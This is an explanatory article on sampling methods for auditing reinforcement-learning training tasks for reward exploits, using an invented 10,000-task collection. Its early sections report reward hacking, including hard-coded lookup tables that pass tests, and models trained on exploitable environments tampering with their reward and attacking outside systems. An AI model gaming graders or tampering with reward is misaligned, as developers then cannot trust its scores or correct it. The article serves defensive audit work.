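# Stratified and risk-weighted sampling of training tasks for reward-exploit audits

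## What an audit of training tasks inspects, and its two purposes

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers repeat this over thousands of tasks, each with an automatic grader that sets the reward. Some graders give full reward for work the model did not do. An audit of training tasks is a search for such graders. Inspecting every task closely is often too expensive, so an auditor has to choose which ones to inspect. That choice affects what the audit finds and what anyone can conclude about the remaining tasks.

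### Tasks, graders and exploits

A training task consists of an instruction, a working environment and a grader. In a typical programming task, the instruction describes a software bug, the environment is an isolated copy of the software's files, and the grader is a program that runs tests on those files once the model has finished. Many papers call the grader a "verifier". An episode is one attempt at one task during training.

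Benchmarks, the collections of tasks developers use to measure models, are built much like training tasks, and a good deal of the public evidence comes from them. One benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, has 731 public programming tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe each task as an instruction, a snapshot of a code repository, a reference solution, a set of hidden tests, and a program that runs the tests and reads the result. They note that training environments for coding agents use the same format.

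An exploit is a way to earn a task's reward without doing what the task asks. A task is exploitable if its grader accepts at least one exploit. For example, a task might be to write a program that rewrites database queries, with a grader that tests the program on sixteen queries. A submission that only looks up those sixteen queries in a table would pass, even though it would fail on any other query. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports a passing submission like this.

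Researchers define "exploit" differently. Rajan defines it as a submission that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference solution. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, instead ask whether an agent can get the reward without satisfying the instruction. Rajan's definition is wider and includes some harmless differences. The choice of definition can change the count considerably. In one of Rajan's samples, 11 of 49 tasks are exploitable if any difference counts, and 4 are if the difference must appear on an input that the task description mentions.

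### Why rewarded exploits matter

A correct solution and an accepted exploit earn the same reward, so training reinforces both. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write the average reward as the probability of a correct attempt plus the probability of an exploit. The training objective depends only on this sum. If correct attempts fall from 50% to 40% while exploits rise from 5% to 30%, the average reward rises from 55% to 70%, which looks like progress to a developer who watches the reward.

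Moya and colleagues also prove that a monitor using only the training record cannot determine whether any accepted attempts are exploits. A record of every prompt, attempt and grader verdict, with no other information about correctness, has the same statistical distribution whether all the accepted attempts are correct or some are exploits. Detecting exploits therefore needs outside knowledge of what the task required, and an audit is one way to supply it.

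*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, concludes that the damage depends more on the structure of the errors than on their frequency. If a grader randomly accepts a share *a* of wrong attempts and rejects a share *b* of correct ones, the gap in expected reward between correct and wrong work shrinks from 1 to 1 − *a* − *b*. As long as the gap stays positive, these errors mostly slow training down. Errors that the model can learn to trigger are worse. In one controlled experiment in the survey, researchers altered the grader of some arithmetic tasks so that it also rewarded any response containing a certain word. After training, 0.6% of the model's first attempts were correct, compared with 85.6% under the unaltered grader.

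In a counterexample from the survey, training on programming tasks with leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate test problems by only 0.20 points. Exploitable tasks can therefore cause harm in a training run, but do not always.

Habits learned on exploitable tasks may also spread to other situations. After a summer of incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside computer systems without permission, Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls defective environments "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior". Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on 80 real environments it knew to be exploitable. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside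 infrastructure and tampered with its own reward, while the same model before that training did nothing comparable. This was an extreme case because all 80 environments were defective, so it does not show what a few per cent of bad tasks would do. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also describes training on exploitable environments, and its results are consistent with a milder effect, in which the learned behaviour carries over only to similar tasks.

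### Accepting wrong work and rejecting correct work

Dan and colleagues define a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A grader can break this rule by accepting wrong work (a false positive) or rejecting correct work (a false negative). Exploits depend on false positives, which are the subject here.

Published defect counts often mix the two. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, but this figure covers both overly strict tests that fail correct solutions and thin tests that pass incomplete ones. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), but filed only 56 of them under defects that give the answer away or leave part of the work unchecked. Treating all 480 as exploitable would therefore greatly overstate the problem.

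The two errors overlap in one case, when a grader rejects all honest work, because any attempt it rewards is then an exploit. Anthropic counts environments that are impossible to solve without cheating as harmful.

Whether a task is exploitable is also a separate question from its grader's false-positive rate, which is an average over some set of wrong attempts. A grader might accept one ordinary wrong attempt in ten thousand and still be exploitable, because a model under training can learn to produce that one attempt repeatedly. The model does not need to read the grader's code to learn this, since *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that repeated rewards are enough.

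### Finding exploitable tasks and estimating how common they are

One purpose of an audit is to find exploitable tasks so that the developer can repair or remove them. During a freeze of its training environments in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged over 10% of those in production for various problems and reinstated them only after repair. An audit serves this purpose well if it finds many exploitable tasks, or the most harmful ones, per inspection.

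The other purpose is to estimate how common exploitable tasks are in the whole collection, including tasks nobody inspected. Rajan argues that people who assemble training sets need this estimate before they commit computing power to a run. For this purpose, a good audit gives an estimate close to the true rate, with an accurate margin of error.

"How common" can mean two things. Suppose there are *N* tasks, and let *y* be 1 if a task is exploitable and 0 otherwise.

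- The **task-level flaw rate** is the sum of *y* over all tasks, divided by *N*. It is the share of tasks in the collection that are exploitable.
- The **episode-weighted flaw rate** multiplies each task's *y* by its episode share, the fraction of all training attempts that the developer spends on that task, and adds up the products. It is the share of training attempts that go to exploitable tasks.

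A developer can use the task-level rate to estimate how much repair work is needed. The episode-weighted rate is closer to the model's exposure, but it counts every attempt at an exploitable task, whether or not the attempt used an exploit.

### Strata, risk scores and inclusion probabilities

An auditor who knows something about the tasks in advance can use that knowledge to draw a better sample. A stratum is a group of tasks that share a feature, such as the type of grader, and the auditor defines it before drawing the sample. A risk score is a number, also known before inspection, that ranks tasks by how likely or how harmful an exploit would be. Strata and risk scores both let the auditor give some tasks a better chance of inspection than others. A task's inclusion probability is the chance that it enters the sample. If the auditor draws 100 tasks at random from a stratum of 500, each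 has an inclusion probability of 0.2. The sample can't support conclusions about a task whose inclusion probability is zero, however many other tasks the auditor inspects.

Five features are natural candidates for forming strata or scores:

- **Grader type.** Unit tests try a program on a limited list of inputs, so anything off the list goes unchecked. A grader that compares a final answer with an answer key leaves less room. A language model that scores work against a rubric may give credit to text that only looks right; *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) associates over-crediting with model graders and wrongful rejection with rule-based ones. A grader that rewards speed has to check the output and also take a trustworthy time measurement, and either step can fail. Gupta and Joshi caution that the direction of a grader's errors depends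 more on what it checks and who built it than on its family, which would make type a coarse guide.
- **Grader complexity.** More code means more places for a mistake. But a very short grader may simply check too little, so the direction of the effect is not obvious beforehand.
- **Reward size.** A larger reward should pull the model harder towards whatever earned it. Some training methods cancel part of this. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, training subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all of a task's rewards by ten changes almost nothing.
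- **Episode share.** More attempts give the model more chances to stumble on an exploit, and more rounds of reinforcement once it has.
- **Past exploits.** Tasks from one source often share grading code, so an exploit in one is a reason to suspect its relatives. The weakness of this feature is that a record of past exploits exists only where somebody has looked.

Episode share and reward size mainly affect how much harm an exploit would do, while the other features help predict whether one exists. A risk score can combine harm and likelihood, and the auditor should know which contributes more to the score.

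### Why inspections are scarce

Using a model to attack tasks costs very little. In Rajan's audit, the attacking model's proposals for 50 programming tasks cost $1.43, or about three cents a task. At that price, a developer could attack every task in a collection. Zeng and colleagues ran three models against 1,860 tasks.

An audit produces suspected exploits that still need checking. In that second audit, 4,848 attempts passed the graders. A model acting as judge classed a quarter of them as something other than exploits, and people then checked by hand only the first 49 environments where the judge had found an exploit. Rajan found that an attacker with no access to the reference solution had written the genuine fix in 28 of its 91 passing submissions. Running each submission alongside the reference solution resolves many such cases with little effort, but this needs a reliable reference,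 and someone must still judge whether a difference in behaviour is a fault.

Expert review accounts for most of an audit's cost. OpenAI's automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one, for a total of 1,430 reviews before any disagreement was investigated further. Dan and colleagues report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the same benchmark. In their summary, they give those hours alongside all 731 tasks, but in their account of the method, the hours were spent on the 200 tasks that automated audits had flagged, at about two hours a task. At that pace, 10,000 tasks would take about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one engineer. This estimate is rough because engineers can use a flag to see where to look, so an unflagged task might take longer. Anthropic's flagged environments also needed a human decision, and by spring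 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them.

An inspection is one close examination of one task by a person, an attacking model, or both. The auditor can carry out only a fixed number of inspections.

### An invented collection of 10,000 tasks

The effect of dividing inspections differently among strata is easiest to see in a collection whose true state is known. The example below is invented, and its figures are not estimates of any real collection. It has 10,000 tasks in four strata, and the auditor can make 400 inspections. Within a stratum, every task receives the same number of episodes.

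| Stratum | Tasks | Share exploitable | Exploitable tasks | Episode share | Share of all episodes spent on exploitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repository tasks with unit tests | 6,000 | 5% | 300 | 40% | 2.0% |
| B: exact-answer tasks | 2,500 | 1% | 25 | 20% | 0.2% |
| C: tasks graded by a model with a rubric | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 25% | 5.0% |
| D: tasks scored by measured speed | 500 | 50% | 250 | 15% | 7.5% |
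| Whole collection | 10,000 | 7.75% | 775 | 100% | 14.7% |

The true task-level flaw rate is 7.75%. The episode-weighted rate is nearly twice as high, at 14.7%, because tasks in C and D receive more episodes each than tasks in A and B. Stratum A has the most exploitable tasks, but about half of all episodes run on exploitable tasks are in D. The auditor knows the stratum sizes and episode shares from the start and has to learn the rest. Real inspections miss some exploits, but for now we assume that inspecting an exploitable task always reveals an exploit.

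An auditor who inspected 400 tasks drawn at random from the whole collection would find 31 exploitable ones on average, and the share in the sample would be a fair estimate of the collection's true share, 7.75%. If all 400 came from stratum D, the auditor would find about 200, but the share in the sample would be close to 50%, and the auditor would miss all 525 exploitable tasks in the other strata.

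## Sampling theory: dividing inspections to estimate the overall flaw rate

An auditor who wants the overall flaw rate can inspect some tasks from every stratum and combine the results. Survey statisticians developed this method for populations and businesses, using districts or groups of similarly sized firms as strata, and their formulas apply unchanged to training tasks.

### The stratified estimate and its error

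Suppose stratum h contains N_h of the collection's N tasks, so that its weight is W_h = N_h / N. The auditor draws n_h tasks from it at random, inspects them, and finds that a share r_h is exploitable. Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, multiplies each stratum's sample rate by the stratum's weight and adds up the products:

estimate = Σ W_h r_h

In the invented collection of 10,000 tasks, suppose the auditor inspects 237, 45, 73 and 45 tasks from strata A, B, C and D and finds 12, 0, 15 and 22 exploitable ones. The estimated overall flaw rate is 0.6 × 12/237 + 0.25 × 0/45 + 0.1 × 15/73 + 0.05 × 22/45, or 7.5%. The unweighted sample rate, 49 of 400 or 12.3%, is far too high because C and D, which have the highest flaw rates, make up a larger share of the sample than of the collection.

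Over repeated samples, the weighted estimate averages out to the true flaw rate. Neyman (1934) stresses in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* that this requires only random draws within strata and some draws from every stratum. The auditor does not have to assume anything about how flaws are spread through the collection.

A single sample will still miss the true rate by some amount. The variance of the estimate measures the typical size of that error, squared:

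variance = Σ W_h² × (S_h² / n_h) × (1 − n_h / N_h)

Here S_h is the standard deviation within stratum h. For a yes/no property such as being exploitable, it is very nearly √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the stratum's true flaw rate. The last factor corrects for finite strata and falls to zero when the auditor inspects a whole stratum, which leaves no uncertainty about it. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors gives the usual 95% margin. The standard errors below omit the finite-stratum correction, which would lower the main ones by only 0.02 or 0.03 percentage points.

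Only variation within strata, not differences between them, contributes to the variance of the estimate, so good strata group tasks that resemble each other. If every task in a stratum were exploitable, or every task sound, one inspection would be enough to find that stratum's flaw rate.

### Proportional allocation

The simplest method, proportional allocation, gives each stratum a share of the inspections equal to its share of the tasks. In the example, the strata get 240, 100, 40 and 20 inspections. The unweighted share of exploitable tasks in the sample then equals the weighted estimate, which makes the result easy to compute and explain.

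In the example, proportional allocation has a standard error of 1.22 percentage points, compared with 1.34 for a simple random sample of 400 tasks from the whole collection. The difference in variance is Σ W_h (p_h − p)² / n, where p is the overall flaw rate and n is the number of inspections. Stratification therefore helps more when flaw rates differ more between strata. About three quarters of the reduction in variance here comes from stratum D, which holds 5% of the tasks and has a flaw rate of 50%.

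*Stratified Sampling Examples* (Junker, 2012) illustrates the same point with three equally large urns of coloured balls. When 10%, 50% and 90% of the balls are yellow, drawing ten from each urn cuts the variance to about 62% of what a simple random sample would give. When the shares are 10%, 20% and 30%, the two methods give about the same variance.

### Neyman allocation

Proportional allocation doesn't account for some strata varying more internally than others. The division with the smallest variance is the one that minimizes Σ a_h² / n_h, where a_h = W_h S_h. The finite correction only subtracts a constant, so it doesn't affect which division is best.

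1. One more inspection in stratum h lowers its term from a_h² / n_h to a_h² / (n_h + 1). The reduction is a_h² / (n_h(n_h + 1)), which is close to (a_h / n_h)².
2. If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, the auditor can lower the total by moving an inspection from the second to the first. At the best division, the reductions are therefore equal, apart from rounding.
3. Equal reductions mean that a_h / n_h is the same in every stratum. So n_h is proportional to W_h S_h, or equivalently to N_h S_h.
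4. The numbers must add up to n, which gives n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_h S_h. The variance at this division is (Σ W_h S_h)² / n.

Yu, Zhai and Sra show in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) that assigning inspections one at a time, each to the stratum where it most reduces the variance of the estimate, also gives the best whole-number division.

Neyman derived the rule by splitting the variance into three terms. Only one term depends on how the inspections are divided among the strata, and it is zero when n_h is proportional to N_h S_h. The rule is named after him, although Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe a bitter dispute over who first proved some of the basic results in sampling theory.

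For the example, the calculation runs as follows.

| Stratum | N_h | p_h | S_h | N_h S_h | Share of inspections | Inspections out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 5% | 0.218 | 1,308 | 59% | 237 |
| B | 2,500 | 1% | 0.099 | 249 | 11% | 45 |
| C | 1,000 | 20% | 0.400 | 400 | 18% | 73 |
| D | 500 | 50% | 0.500 | 250 | 11% | 45 |

The riskiest stratum, D, and the safest, B, get the same number of inspections because D's tasks vary about five times as much as B's, but B has five times as many tasks.

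Among strata of equal size, Neyman allocation assigns the most inspections to those with flaw rates closest to 50%, not to those with the highest flaw rates. The standard deviation of a yes/no property is largest at 50% and falls on both sides, so a stratum where 98% of tasks are exploitable has the same S_h as one where 2% are. If D's flaw rate rose from 50% to 98%, its allocation would drop from 45 inspections to 14. A few inspections would show that nearly every task in D is flawed, and more would hardly change the overall estimate. An auditor who wants a list of tasks to repair would probably divide the inspections quite differently.

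The formula sometimes assigns a stratum more inspections than it has tasks. A sampling manual from DaCoTA, a European road-safety research project, gives an example in which the formula gives a sample size of 93 for a group of 60 shipping companies. The remedy is to inspect the whole stratum and reapply the formula to the other strata with the remaining budget.

### Why the gain is modest

Neyman allocation lowers the standard error in the example from 1.22 to 1.10 points. Proportional allocation would need about 489 inspections to match the precision Neyman allocation achieves with 400. That is a modest gain for a method that requires the auditor to know the strata's flaw rates in advance.

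| Division of 400 inspections | A | B | C | D | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample (average numbers) | 240 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 1.34 |
| Proportional | 240 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 1.22 |
| Halfway between proportional and Neyman | 239 | 72 | 57 | 32 | 1.13 |
| Neyman | 237 | 45 | 73 | 45 | 1.10 |

Neyman allocation reduces the variance by Σ W_h (S_h − S̄)² / n relative to proportional allocation, where S̄ is the weighted average of the standard deviations. This reduction is large only if the standard deviations differ widely, and for yes/no properties they rarely do. The flaw rate rises tenfold from stratum A to stratum D, from 5% to 50%, but the standard deviation only rises from 0.22 to 0.5. Stratum A holds 60% of the tasks and its standard deviation is almost equal to S̄, so its allocation barely changes. The entire reduction comes from moving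 about 55 inspections from B to C and D.

Optimal allocation can give much larger gains when the measured quantity has no upper limit. In DaCoTA's shipping example for estimating average turnover, the three groups have standard deviations of 6, 15 and 70, and proportional allocation gives an estimate with more than four times the variance that optimal allocation does.

Junker concludes that proportional allocation usually captures most of the benefit of stratifying. His version of the optimal rule omits the stratum sizes, which weakens his comparison. When the sizes are included, the optimal allocation in his yes/no example still reduces the variance by less than a tenth compared with proportional allocation, so his conclusion seems right for ordinary flaw rates.

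The division of inspections matters more when an auditor wants the episode-weighted flaw rate. Every task within a stratum of the example receives the same number of episodes, so the same formulas apply with each stratum's episode share in place of W_h. Proportional allocation has a standard error of 2.38 points because it gives only 60 inspections to C and D, which together receive 40% of all episodes. Making n_h proportional to episode share times S_h gives the strata 124, 28, 142 and 106 inspections and lowers the standard error to 1.41 points. An auditor should therefore decide which of the two rates to estimate before dividing the inspections.

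### When inspections differ in cost

A repository task with a long test suite may take an engineer hours to examine, while an exact-answer task may take minutes. Let c_h be the cost of one inspection in stratum h, and let the budget limit the total, Σ c_h n_h. What should now be equal across strata is the reduction in variance per unit of cost, (a_h / n_h)² / c_h. This gives

n_h proportional to N_h S_h / √c_h

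Cochran derives the rule from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products. Applied here, it states that

(Σ a_h² / n_h) × (Σ c_h n_h) ≥ (Σ a_h √c_h)²

with equality only when n_h is proportional to a_h / √c_h. The left side is variance times cost, and the right side does not depend on the division. The same proportions are therefore best whether the auditor has a fixed budget and wants the smallest error, or has a target error and wants the lowest cost.

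Because of the square root, a stratum where each inspection takes four times as long gets half as many inspections as it otherwise would, relative to the others. Suppose that in the example an inspection takes two hours in A and half an hour elsewhere. The plain Neyman division would then take 555.5 hours. Adjusting the division for inspection time allows 207, 78, 126 and 79 inspections in the same hours, 490 in all, and lowers the standard error from 1.10 to 1.05 points. Even a fourfold difference in inspection time has little effect on precision here, mainly because A is too large and too uncertain for the auditor to inspect far fewer of its tasks.

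### Guessing the flaw rates

Neyman allocation depends on p_h, which the auditor is trying to estimate. Neyman suggested a preliminary enquiry, now usually called a pilot, in which the investigator inspects a few units in each stratum, estimates the standard deviations, and divides the remaining inspections accordingly. He warned that a wrong adjustment can make the estimate worse than it would be under proportional allocation. He considered proportional allocation the best general advice for an investigator with no usable information about the strata.

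Small errors in the guesses do little harm. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a Statistics Canada article on business surveys, studies compromises between proportional and Neyman allocation and proves that the variance changes little near the best allocation. In the example above, the division halfway between the two achieves about three quarters of the possible reduction in variance, so an auditor who only half trusts the guesses can use it and lose very little precision.

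A pilot that finds no exploitable tasks in a stratum is much more damaging. The estimated flaw rate and the estimated S_h are then both zero, so the formula assigns the stratum no further inspections. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) describes the same failure in experiments with treatment and control groups, where the mathematics is the same. If all of a group's pilot observations are identical, the group gets no observations in the main study.

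With rare flaws this happens often. Suppose the auditor of the invented collection first inspects 20 tasks from each stratum. The auditor has a 36% chance of finding no flaws in A, an 82% chance of finding none in B, and about a 29% chance of finding none in either. An auditor who finds none in either and then follows the formula literally will spend all 320 remaining inspections on C and D. The final estimate will be around 4.5%, with a calculated standard error of roughly 0.34 percentage points, while the true rate is 7.75%. The reported margin of error is small because the formula treats A and B as having no exploitable tasks, when they have 325 between them.

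Small pilots can also mislead in less extreme ways. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an even split between two groups, particularly if the groups vary about equally. An uneven division then has no benefit, but chance differences in the pilot produce one anyway. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) reports simulations with yes/no errors in which dividing the budget based on a tiny pilot gave 3.8 to 37.9 times the squared error of the ideal division, while sampling equal numbers from each stratum gave less than 1.5 times.

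Three remedies are available, and an auditor can combine them.

Every stratum should get a minimum number of inspections. Cochran notes that estimating a stratum's variance takes at least two, but two is far too few when flaws are rare. If 5% of a stratum's tasks are flawed, two tasks drawn from it will both be sound about 90% of the time. A floor of 20 or 30 per stratum is more sensible in a budget of 400, and the auditor should keep to it whatever the pilot finds. Morikawa and colleagues also recommend minimum quotas because dividing inspections only to estimate the overall average can leave a small group almost unexamined, even if that group matters in its own right.

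To smooth the estimates, the auditor can add one imaginary exploitable task and one imaginary sound task to each stratum's pilot before computing its rate. A stratum with no exploitable tasks among the 20 in its pilot then has an estimated rate of 1/22, or 4.5%, and a standard deviation of 0.21. If the pilot includes 0, 0, 4 and 10 exploitable tasks in the four strata, the smoothed estimates divide the inspections into 205, 85, 69 and 41. A fresh sample divided this way has a standard error of 1.14 points, close to the ideal 1.10, even though the pilot included no exploitable tasks from A or B.

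Yamin's rule for two groups serves the same purpose more formally. It applies Neyman's formula to the midpoint of a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation, instead of to the estimate itself. If a pilot finds no exploitable tasks out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the flaw rate extends from 0 to about 17%, so the interval for the standard deviation extends from 0 to 0.37. Its midpoint, 0.19, is near A's true value of 0.22. When the pilot is small, the intervals are wide, so the rule divides inspections almost evenly between the groups.

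The auditor can inspect in several waves and revise the division as results come in, instead of fixing it after one pilot. Yu and colleagues add a margin to each stratum's estimated variance that shrinks as inspections accumulate, so a stratum with no flaws in its first few inspections still gets more inspections. Each stratum's sample size then depends on earlier results. A stratum that looks sound by chance gets fewer later inspections, so its low estimate is less likely to be corrected, which can bias a simple estimate of the flaw rate downward.

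Yamin finds that a pilot of about n^(2/3) observations works well for two-group experiments with a total budget of n, which means 100 out of 1,000 or 54 out of 400. Split evenly over four strata, 54 inspections come to about 14 each, and inspecting 14 tasks in stratum A would turn up no flaws about half the time. Even a pilot of a reasonable size therefore needs a floor or smoothing.

### Too many strata

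Forming a stratum for every combination of grader type, source, length and reward size can leave too few inspections in each. With 40 strata and 400 inspections, each stratum gets ten on average. Ten inspections in a stratum with a 5% flaw rate find no flaws 60% of the time, so most estimated standard deviations would be zero, and both the division of inspections and the margin of error would be unreliable.

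The benefit of finer strata is also limited. Splitting a stratum into parts with the same flaw rate leaves the variance of the estimate unchanged. Junker, citing experiments by Cochran, reports gains with two to six strata and diminishing returns after that. Adding strata makes the standard deviations harder to learn, and in Yu and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the excess variance over the ideal division grows in proportion to the number of strata. An auditor with a few hundred inspections would do better to merge groups with similar expected flaw rates before sampling.

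### Tasks that share a grader

One mistake in shared grading code can make hundreds of tasks exploitable. If the auditor draws tasks one at a time at random from a stratum's full list, the formulas above still give the right standard error for the flaw rate in that list. They fail if the auditor draws tasks in batches, for instance by choosing some graders and inspecting several tasks under each because setting up a grader takes the most time. Later inspections in a batch add less information than inspections of unrelated tasks would.

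Let m be the number of tasks the auditor inspects under each chosen grader. Let ρ be the correlation between tasks with the same grader: it is 0 if a flaw in one task is no guide to the others, and 1 if such tasks are always all exploitable or all sound. For m unrelated tasks, the variance of the number of exploitable ones is m S². Correlation adds ρ S² for each ordered pair of tasks, and there are m(m − 1) such pairs. The total is m S² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ), and the factor by which the variance has grown is the design effect:

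design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the auditor spends 400 inspections on 40 graders with ten tasks each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 400 inspections are worth only about 73 independent ones, and the standard error of an otherwise simple random sample rises from 1.34 to 3.1 points. With 200 graders and two tasks each, the design effect is 1.5 and the standard error is 1.6 points. Either loss of precision is larger than the full gain from Neyman allocation in the example, so an auditor should deal with shared graders before refining the division among strata.

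Neyman gave similar advice about census districts. Neighbouring people tend to resemble each other, so he preferred 3,000 small units to 30 large ones. He compared the choice to gambling £100 on an even chance, where the result of a single bet is unpredictable but a hundred £1 bets will almost certainly leave the gambler within £15 or £20 of the starting sum.

The practical remedy is to sample the shared graders first. The auditor lists the distinct graders in each stratum, draws as many as the budget allows, and inspects one or two tasks under each. If a flaw is in the shared code, one finding may settle the status of every task that uses it, and the auditor should count it for all of them. A sound grader does not clear its tasks, because each task also has its own tests or answer key, which can be faulty.

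Graders also differ greatly in how many tasks they cover. If three graders score half of a stratum's tasks, a random sample of graders could easily miss all three, and the estimate would vary widely from one sample to the next. The auditor should put such graders in their own stratum, inspect all of them, and sample only from the rest.

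## Sampling theory: dividing inspections to find exploits

An auditor who wants to find exploits to repair should divide inspections differently from one who wants a precise estimate of the overall rate. The best division depends on whether the goal is to find as many exploitable tasks as possible, at least one, or every kind of exploit.

### Finding as many exploitable tasks as possible

A task drawn at random from stratum h is exploitable with probability p_h, so n_h inspections there find n_h p_h exploitable tasks on average. Over all strata,

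expected finds = Σ n_h p_h

Moving an inspection to a stratum with a higher flaw rate always raises this sum. The auditor should therefore inspect every task in the stratum with the highest flaw rate before starting on the next highest. In the invented collection, an auditor with 400 inspections finds on average 31 exploitable tasks under proportional allocation, 49 under Neyman allocation, and 200 if all the inspections go to stratum D. With 700 inspections, the auditor would inspect all 500 tasks in D, use the other 200 inspections on C, and find about 290.

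If exploits differ in harm and inspections differ in length, the auditor should rank strata by p_h v_h / c_h, where v_h is the average harm of an exploitable task and c_h is the time an inspection takes. Suppose harm is proportional to the number of episodes a task receives, which is 0.03% of all episodes for each task in D and 0.025% for each task in C. D then still ranks first unless its inspections take more than three times as long as C's. Repairing the 200 tasks found in D would lower the episode-weighted flaw rate from 14.7% to 8.7%, while repairing the 31 found under proportional allocation would lower it by only 0.6 percentage points.

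### Finding at least one

Sometimes one find is enough to settle a decision, for instance when a developer will reject a batch of tasks that contains any exploit of a severe kind. What matters then is the detection probability, the chance that the audit finds at least one exploitable task of that kind. Let p_h now be the share of stratum h's tasks that have this kind of exploit. One inspection misses it with probability 1 − p_h, and n_h inspections all miss it with probability (1 − p_h)^(n_h). Multiplying over the strata gives

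detection probability = 1 − Π (1 − p_h)^(n_h)

This formula treats the draws as independent, as if the auditor put each task back before drawing the next. Statisticians call this sampling with replacement. An auditor has no reason to draw the same task twice, so the exact formula uses the hypergeometric distribution. If M_h of the stratum's N_h tasks have the exploit,

detection probability = 1 − Π [C(N_h − M_h, n_h) / C(N_h, n_h)]

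where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each fraction is the share of possible samples that contain none of the M_h tasks. The two formulas nearly agree when the auditor inspects a small part of each stratum.

If the audit only needs to find one exploit of any kind, how the inspections are divided hardly matters in the example. Ten inspections in D would all find nothing less than once in a thousand audits. The division becomes important when the exploit is rare.

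An auditor who knows only the order of the strata's flaw rates can still improve the chance of finding a flaw. Moving one inspection from a stratum with rate p_i to one with a higher rate p_j multiplies the chance of finding no flaws by (1 − p_j) / (1 − p_i), which is less than 1. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997), in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, extend this to compare whole divisions of inspections. They rank strata from the highest failure rate to the lowest. One division is at least as likely as another to find a failure if it places at least as many inspections in the top stratum, in the top two combined, in the top three combined, and so on. They suggest using complexity and past failures to judge the order.

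Their proof assumes draws with replacement. *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement* (Leung, Tse and colleagues, 2000) gives an exception for draws without replacement. In that example, the division that favours the worse group has a 92.85% chance of finding a failure and the other division has a 92.88% chance, a difference small enough for an auditor to ignore.

### Missing no kind of exploit

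Suppose 5 of the 25 exploitable tasks in stratum B have an unsuspected kind of exploit that occurs nowhere else. The auditor has about an 18% chance of catching it with 100 inspections in B, about a 9% chance with 45, and no chance with none, however many exploits the auditor finds in D.

| Division of 400 inspections | A | B | C | D | Expected finds | Chance of catching the exploit in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
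| Proportional | 240 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 31 | 18% |
| Neyman | 237 | 45 | 73 | 45 | 49 | 9% |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 18% |
| Half proportional, half in D | 120 | 50 | 20 | 210 | 116 | 10% |
| All in D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 200 | 0% |

A reliable search for rare exploits needs far more inspections. The exact formula gives these numbers for stratum B's 2,500 tasks:

| Tasks in B with the exploit | Inspections for a 95% chance of catching it |
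|---|---|
| 1 | 2,375 |
| 5 | 1,126 |
| 25 | 281 |
| 100 | 73 |

The simpler formula gives 1,497 inspections in the five-task case, a third more than needed, because it ignores that fewer tasks remain after each inspection. The numbers in the table are minimums, since real inspections miss some exploits.

The exact formula gives the same answer if the number of inspections and the number of exploitable tasks are swapped. An auditor can use this to work out which exploits a fixed number of inspections can catch. With 100 inspections in B, the chance of catching an exploit reaches 95% only if it affects at least 73 tasks. With the 45 inspections that Neyman allocation gives B, it would have to affect at least 160.

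The best way to divide inspections among strata depends on the kind of exploit the auditor wants to find. If an exploit affects five tasks, the auditor must inspect the same fraction of every stratum (proportional allocation) to have the same chance of finding it wherever it is. If it affects 3% of a stratum, the chance of finding it depends on the number of inspections in that stratum and hardly at all on the stratum's size. About 100 inspections in each stratum give a 95% chance of finding such an exploit, so the equal division in the table would be enough.

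Catching every kind of exploit is harder than catching any particular one. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) point out in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that dividing a problem into parts requires more assurance about each part than about the whole. If each of the four strata has its own exploit, present in five tasks, inspecting 45% of every stratum gives a 95% chance of catching any given exploit but only an 81% chance of catching all four. Raising the chance of catching all four to 95% requires inspecting 58% of every stratum, or about 5,800 tasks.

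When exploits come from shared grading code, the count of exploitable tasks can rise while the auditor learns little. Thirty inspections in D give the auditor a 96% chance of finding a flaw that affects 50 of its 500 tasks. Further inspections may find the same flaw in other tasks, but they add little to the list of known kinds of exploit.

### Dividing inputs in software testing

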